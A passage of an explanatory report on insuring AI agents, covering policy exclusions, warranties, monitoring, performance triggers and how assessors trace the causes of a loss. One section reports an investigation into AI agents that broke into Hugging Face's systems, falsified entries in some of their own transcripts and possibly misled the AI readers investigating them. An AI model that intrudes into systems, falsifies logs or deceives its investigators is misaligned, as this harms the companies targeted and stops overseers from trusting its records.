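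An exclusion of "black-box" systems would apply equally to the March model and the June update, because the retailer couldn't explain either. Even Anthropic concedes, in a disclosure that Bloomberg Law quotes, that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". Read literally, the exclusion would leave the retailer with almost no cover. If the retailer could satisfy the clause by describing the agent's purpose and tools, the clause would do nothing about the update. An insurer that wants explanations would do better to require a record of the instructions, documents and tool calls behind each answer, which the retailer can keep.

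### Promises in the application

Insurers also ask applicants for the missing facts. Hopkins suggests asking who checks the AI's output, what qualifications they have and how the business trains the people who use the system. Underwriters now also request evaluation results and human review procedures, according to *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, Help Net Security's interview with Reed Smith lawyer David Halbreich. When the policy incorporates the application, an answer such as "a person approves every refund above $100" can become a warranty, which means the cover depends on that answer being true.

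A cyber insurance case shows that a company can lose its coverage over one disputed answer. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, had a $1 million cyber policy from Travelers. According to JD Supra, its chief executive had to sign a statement about multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, during the application. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers alleged that ICS used the second proof only for its firewall and not for the server that was attacked, according to Reed Smith (2022). Travelers sued in July to rescind the policy, or cancel it as if it had never existed. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully* reports that ICS agreed in August to a judgment rescinding it, so no court ruled on whether the statement was false or how much it mattered.

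Lockton explains that under US law an insurer can generally rescind a policy even over an honest mistake, if the mistake concerned a material fact, meaning one that would have affected the decision to accept the risk. The mistake need not have contributed to the loss. If the retailer wrongly stated that staff review large refunds, it could lose its cover for an unrelated bookcase claim.

The threat of voiding a policy is useful where the policyholder knows the answer. ICS could look at its own login settings, and the retailer can check its refund limit, its logs and whether it has disclosed every test run. A retailer that privately saw 12 failures in 3,000 tests has good reason to disclose them if hiding them could void the policy.

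The threat of a refused claim achieves much less when the retailer has to warrant a fact about a model it can't inspect, such as that the model has no hidden triggers or hasn't changed since the audit. Careful and careless retailers would both sign, since neither can check, so the warranty doesn't help the insurer tell them apart and only gives it a reason to refuse a claim later.

A false warranty can defeat a larger share of claims than its odds of being false suggest, because it is more likely to be false in years with a claim. Suppose a developer warrants that it won't change the model, but there is a one in ten chance that it does so at the start of the year. Suppose also that the change makes dangerous bookcase advice five times as common, which raises the chance of at least one claim in the year from about 18% to 63%. The model would then have changed in about 28% of the years with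 a claim, and the false warranty would defeat the claims in those years.

Halbreich advises policyholders to limit their answers to what the signer knows, to require that a misstatement be material, and to rule out rescission of the whole policy. A risk manager can vouch for a company's rules more easily than for whether staff follow them. Insurers can reasonably object that a promise limited to the signer's knowledge rewards a retailer for not looking for problems. It would be fairer for the retailer to promise to check the model for changes every day and report any it finds, without guaranteeing that the model will stay the same.

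The developer is in the best position to make promises about the model, but it has no contract with the retailer's insurer. Its standard terms may also cap its liability to the retailer at a year's fees.

### Monitoring during the policy

Insurers can monitor an AI system by having the policyholder promise to check it and report the results. An article on Mondaq lists what insurers could ask for, including telemetry (data that the system sends automatically, such as error counts), tests for gradual changes in behaviour, records of how often staff overrule the AI, and controls on updates. It suggests that insurers may treat monitoring as they treat multi-factor authentication, with higher deductibles, lower limits or no cover for businesses that lack it.

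Under such a policy, the retailer might report its conversations, refunds and corrections every month and give notice before it changes the refund tool or returns page. It could report the developer's changes only after detecting them, for example by sending the model the same few prompts every day.

Notice of a model update is useful to the insurer mainly if it can then act, usually by changing the price. The chain of shops with 2 million conversations a year, whose agent passed 3,000 tests, had an expected loss from wrong refunds of about $167,000. If the developer updates the model and three of 3,000 new tests fail, the same calculation gives about $1.17 million, seven times as much. An insurer that could raise the premium to match would carry the risk of a bad update only until the next test, and the chain would bear the rest. The two sides might agree to cap the increase, or to let the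 chain keep its old price if it returns to the earlier version.

Monitoring raises privacy objections, because the retailer's logs contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. The insurer can do most of its pricing from counts, and it could read a small sample of conversations with the names removed. The logs could also be used against the retailer. Mondaq expects gaps in logs, ignored alerts and known problems to become grounds for disputing claims. A retailer that records a dozen near misses and fixes ten gives the insurer evidence that it knew about the other two. Unless the policy protects businesses that report problems promptly, they have an incentive to record less.

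Cost is a smaller objection for the retailer than for a tiny shop. If an employee spends three minutes on one in every hundred conversations, or 2,000 a year, the work takes 100 hours and costs $3,000 at $30 an hour. That is far less than the roughly $200,000 a year that the insurer expects to pay. But a shop with a tenth of the traffic would need the same software and almost as much preparation. Trout and colleagues concede that thorough underwriting is still too hands-on for many customers. Insurers also compete on convenience, and Big "I" reports that one planned AI policy would not include "invasive, time-consuming audits".

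### Paying for a measured shortfall

An insurer can avoid many arguments about why something went wrong by paying when a measurement passes a set threshold. Some policies pay when a defined event occurs instead. National Law Review describes cover, due in January 2027, for a defined "AI Incident", such as an agent acting without a required approval. The tool's records should usually show whether that happened.

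A performance trigger bases payment on a failure rate instead. Suppose the retailer's agent mishandled 1% of test complaints in March. Every quarter, an independent tester sends the agent 2,300 new complaints of the same kind, and the insurer pays $50,000 if it mishandles 35 or more. If the rate is still 1%, the tester should see about 23 failures, and the chance of a payment is about 1%. If the rate has doubled to 2%, the chance is about 96%.

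The cause doesn't matter, whether the developer updated the model, the retailer left an old returns page online, or a filter broke. The same unannounced update in June that would end the cover under a schedule of dated versions would lead to a payment under this policy. Neither side has to explain the model or warrant anything about its internal workings, but they do have to agree on the questions, the grading and who carries them out.

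Paying regardless of cause also creates moral hazard, since the retailer could neglect its returns page and still collect. If the insurer excluded the retailer's own mistakes, the two would again have to argue about cause. The insurer could instead set the payment below the likely loss, so that the retailer would not expect to profit from a failure. The fixed sum may also differ greatly from the actual loss, since the retailer would receive $50,000 whether the extra mistakes cost it $5,000 or $500,000.

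Trout and colleagues regard performance guarantees as narrow and expect them to become a smaller part of the AI insurance market.

A trigger works only for failures that are common enough to count, and dangerous bookcase advice is far too rare. The retailer would therefore still depend on liability cover, and on its exclusions and promises, for the injury claims that make up nearly all of its expected loss.

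## What can be established after a loss

A bookcase comes off a customer's wall and badly injures her, and her lawyer writes that the furniture retailer's AI agent had told her how to attach it. No performance trigger covers an injury like this, so the retailer claims on its liability policy. The insurer sends a claims assessor, who investigates losses and recommends what to pay. The assessor has to answer five questions, and different parties hold the evidence for each.

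| Question | Most useful records | Who usually holds them | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Transcript, tool calls, payments, the customer's screenshots | Retailer or vendor; customer | Whether the record is complete and unaltered |
| Which version did it? | Model name and time of each answer; dated copies of instructions, documents and settings | Retailer for its own files; developer for the model, filters and routing | Changes the developer made under the same model name |
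| Why did it happen? | Everything the model received, and the same version to test again | Retailer and developer, each with a part | Causes of rare failures, or of failures in a model the developer has withdrawn |
| Who is responsible? | Contracts, approvals, records of who changed what | Retailer, vendor and developer | How a court would divide the blame |
| Does the policy cover it? | Policy, application, notices of changes | Insurer and retailer | What phrases such as "arising out of" mean |

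Somebody also has to look at the wall. A transcript can't show whether the customer followed the advice or whether the bracket was cracked.

Missing evidence hurts the side that has to prove the disputed point. A policyholder generally has to show that a loss falls within the cover, and an insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. If nobody can find out why the agent gave bad advice, the insurer usually can't rely on an exclusion that depends on the reason.

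### A case decided on a screenshot

Some claims can be decided without determining the cause. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this. Moffatt kept a screenshot, and an Air Canada employee later admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

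That was enough in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada lost two further points because it produced no evidence. It relied on its contract terms but didn't supply them, so that defence failed. It also offered no proof of what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal inferred that such proof would not have helped the airline and accepted the figure of about $380 a flight that Moffatt remembered from a phone call.

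Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need to know. The decision therefore doesn't establish that a language model made up the refund rule. An employee could have typed it into a scripted chatbot years earlier. CSIS lists the case among losses from the "confident generation of false content", but nobody proved that cause. Moffatt would have won either way, but if Air Canada's insurance policy excluded generative AI, its cover might have depended on the cause, which the tribunal had no reason to investigate.

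### Running the conversation again

The bookcase claim is harder. The retailer's log shows that the agent recommended two short screws for a plasterboard wall. If the policy follows Trout and colleagues' proposal, it covers the agent's mistakes but excludes failures of the underlying model, so the assessor also has to find out why the agent gave that advice.

The obvious method is to replay the conversation and see what the system answers. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a safe answer 999 times and a dangerous one once. By the rule of three, an assessor needs about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure again. At two cents each, those replays cost $60.

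An assessor who runs too few replays learns little from failing to reproduce an answer. Suppose a customer has only a screenshot of unsafe advice, and the retailer suspects that she forged it. If the agent gives that advice in one of every 1,000 replays, 100 replays would all come out safe about 90% of the time, so 100 safe replays multiply the odds of forgery by only 1.1. At the same failure rate, 3,000 safe replays multiply the odds by about 20. But if the rate is one in 100,000, 3,000 replays would all come out safe 97% of the time even if the screenshot is real. Such rare answers can still lead to claims, because people bring claims about the conversations that went wrong, and an agent that holds 200,000 conversations a year will have had some very unusual ones.

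If the dangerous answer reappears, the assessor knows that the system can produce it and roughly how often. That makes the customer's account more believable, but a log from the day is better evidence of what the agent told her.

Replay also requires the same system that was in use at the time of the loss. If the developer withdrew the model in June, a test in July examines its successor, which may be safer or more dangerous. A retailer that runs a model with published weights can keep a copy. A retailer that rents a closed model depends on how long the developer keeps old versions available.

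The assessor also needs everything the model received, most of which is missing from a transcript of what the customer saw. The retailer's instructions, the retrieved documents, the tool results, the date and the randomness setting can all change the answer. The tools have to be simulated from the log, because replaying a refund request with the real ones might pay out a second time. If the log doesn't include the assembly guide that the agent read, the assessor may test with today's corrected guide and wrongly conclude that the agent was never at fault.

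### Changing one part at a time

With a complete log and the original model, the assessor can change one part of the conversation, leave the rest alone, and see whether the failure rate moves. These invented results come from 1,000 replays each:

| Change to the recorded conversation | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| Current assembly guide replaces the outdated one | 2 |
| March version of the model replaces the June version | 3 |
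| Previous version of the retailer's instructions | 290 |
| Customer's question in different words | 310 |

The instructions and the customer's wording made no real difference, but the outdated guide and the June model both did. The guide was part of the retailer's data, and the March version of the model almost never repeated its mistake. The retailer can truthfully say that the agent was safe until the developer's update, while the developer can truthfully reply that the model is safe when it reads a correct guide. The accident required both faults, so further replays won't settle how to divide a $2 million claim between the two companies. The division depends on the contract, the law and what each company should have checked.

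Changing one part at a time can also miss the cause when either of two parts can produce the failure on its own. Suppose the retailer's instructions had repeated the guide's bad tip about screws. Correcting only one of them would leave the tip in the other, so the failure rate would hardly change. The assessor has to test the changes in combination. Four parts with two versions each make 16 combinations, and replaying each one 1,000 times would take 16,000 replays and cost about $320.

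Rare failures require far more replays. The assessor needs about 47,000 replays of each version for the usual 80% chance of detecting that an update doubled the failure rate from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. Both sets together cost less than $2,000, which makes sense for a $2 million injury but not for a $500 refund. The grader's false alarms could also outnumber failures this rare.

The choice of comparison affects who gets the blame. An assessor can test the effect of the outdated guide by deleting it, but the agent can't run without a model, so testing the model means replacing it with another. The developer would have a good defence if every leading model repeated the bad tip after reading the guide, but the retailer would have a good complaint if only this one did.

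Establishing the customer's part in the loss may not require an experiment. If she told the agent that her wall was brick, the advice may have been correct for the wall she described. If she invented a scenario to trick the agent into a refund, the transcript will usually show it.

### Asking the agent why

The easiest experiment is to ask the agent why it recommended short screws, but the reply is weak evidence. In a new conversation, the agent has no memory of the old one and can only read the transcript and suggest a plausible reason, as any other reader could. If the developer has since updated the model, the assessor is asking a different one. Explanations a model gives straight away are unreliable too.

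Reasoning that the model wrote before it answered is more useful, because it dates from the event and may have influenced the answer. It might show that the agent read the outdated guide and noticed that the customer's bookcase was heavier than the one in it. But models don't write down everything that affects their answers, and a developer may not give customers the full text. An assessor can treat the reasoning as a lead and test it by replaying the case, for example with a different bookcase weight.

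### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators who examined a serious AI incident in 2026 got far more access than a claims assessor could expect, and still couldn't answer several of these questions. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two people from METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could and couldn't see.

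METR's team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and set the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13, although by its own account related activity had begun in May and continued after July 13. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. An insurer would need that information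 to decide who was responsible.

The investigators' main evidence was a store of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data. At first they received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. A broader search later produced 1,196, some of which were already in the first set, and the investigators substantially revised their report. For example, they had thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

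To check for gaps, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that many transcripts were missing small parts. The underwriter uses the same method when tracing refunds back to their conversations.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't recover these within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times themselves and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. For an insurer, a small timing error could decide whether a loss fell inside the policy period or whether two losses counted as one event.

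The agents had falsified some entries in over 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. A log is much better evidence if the system it describes can't alter it. The retailer should therefore store its logs where the agent has no access and compare them with its payment provider's records. An insurer that makes logging a condition of cover could ask for both.

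The investigators could not use replay to find causes either. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. OpenAI had a security reason to do this, but it meant nobody outside the company could test whether different instructions would have changed the agents' behaviour.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents in the incident. The AI readers overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues expect that some errors remain, and they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. They add that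 they could not have examined so much material in the time they had without AI help.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out. They also admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

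*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* calls the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether it was. One objected to the small team, narrow scope, lack of access to the main model and use of a model involved in the incident to analyse it. Another argued that the report could not be called independent because OpenAI had so much control over it. This critic wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that a law should compel it after serious incidents. A third accepted the limits but thought the report much better than having only the company's account.

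The critics have the stronger case on cause and responsibility, but the report is good evidence of what happened between July 7 and 13, because the investigators could compare the messages with the transcripts and explained how complete each set was. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's own report omitted the specific instructions it had given the agents. The investigators at least summarise them.

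Later arrangements may resolve some of the objections. On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some model design details. The access is still voluntary, so a claims assessor can't rely on it.

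Other companies' records can fill some of the gaps. Forlini reports that Hugging Face published its own technical account on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. In another case, The Next Web reports, two outsiders searching the open web found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language site for programmers and traced them to OpenAI agents. According to Reuters, OpenAI had known for weeks and hadn't made it public. An assessor should therefore also ask for logs from the companies whose systems an agent touched.

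### What European law presumes

The injured customer has less evidence than the assessor, because she has no logs and can't replay anything. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), will soon help claimants in her position. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and holds manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each of these easier.

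A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Defendants can demand evidence from claimants on similar terms.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose what it should, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. These rules include any legal requirement to keep logs. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

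Another presumption, which suits AI particularly well, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but would often have to use logs and replays to do so. If the defendant could run those tests but doesn't, the presumption will often stand.

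A court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence that it has, but keeping no logs could still hurt the defendant. Missing logs would make the claimant's case harder to prove, which could help her show excessive difficulty, and would leave the defendant with nothing to rebut her case. The law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises businesses to preserve evidence about safety, performance and decisions.

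The directive would not have helped Moffatt, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data that people don't use professionally, but not purely financial losses. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so national law governs most other claims. The bookcase injury is a kind of damage the directive covers, but a manufacturer may argue that bad advice is information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. The customer could reply that the defective product is the agent, and that the directive makes manufacturers liable for unexpected behaviour in products designed to develop it. Courts have not yet decided this.

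The directive also affects who has to establish the cause. If both the agent's manufacturer and the maker of a defective component, such as the model, are liable, the customer can recover her full loss from either. The companies or their insurers would then need the replays to divide the bill among themselves. The developer's standard terms might limit what the others could recover from it, but they don't bind the customer. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in how another company had built the agent around its model. A health insurer that had paid for the customer's treatment and taken over her claim could also sue under the directive.

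The version of the system can decide which law applies. The new rules cover products put on the market or into service from December 9, 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by a day. An older agent stays under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring it under the new ones. Under the new rules, a developer can't avoid liability by proving that the defect came from its own later update, so the customer would have less need to know whether the March or the June model answered her.

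The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. According to Jones Day, only Hungary had adopted its law by June 2026, and ten other countries had published drafts, which differed in places. Matheson found that Ireland had not published a draft as of December 4. In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting until January 14, 2027, on treating AI systems as products, but it doesn't expect to publish a final report until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

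### Discovery in American courts

In the United States, the injured customer would rely on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. Discovery normally doesn't change who has to prove what, but it can produce a great deal of evidence. Newspapers and authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have used it to obtain a very large number of ChatGPT conversations.

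On January 5, 2026, a federal judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identities removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and produce only some of the conversations, but the court refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the company keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business.

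A random sample of that size is good evidence of how often a model does something. If ChatGPT copied a protected article in one conversation in a million, the 20 million logs should contain about 20 examples. But the sample would almost certainly not include the conversation a claimant cares about. The injured customer would first need the log of her own exchange. She would need a sample of other customers' questions about wall fixings only if she wanted to show that the retailer should have noticed a pattern.

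She would probably get both from the retailer. OpenAI said its sample of 20 million conversations excluded those from business customers and from companies that build products on its models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). That exclusion applied to one case and doesn't make such logs immune from disclosure. Her lawyers could also demand records from the developer, but a court weighs the burden of a request against what is at stake, and a single injury claim would hardly justify handing over millions of conversations.

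Courts can also order a company to produce evidence about a particular version of its system. In March 2026 a judge told OpenAI to produce another 88 million answers from before it introduced a filter against copying protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those answers can show what the system did without the filter, which testing the current ChatGPT could not. The retailer's assessor faces the same difficulty if the shop corrected its assembly guide the day after the accident. Unless somebody saved the old guide, nobody can test what the agent would have done with it.
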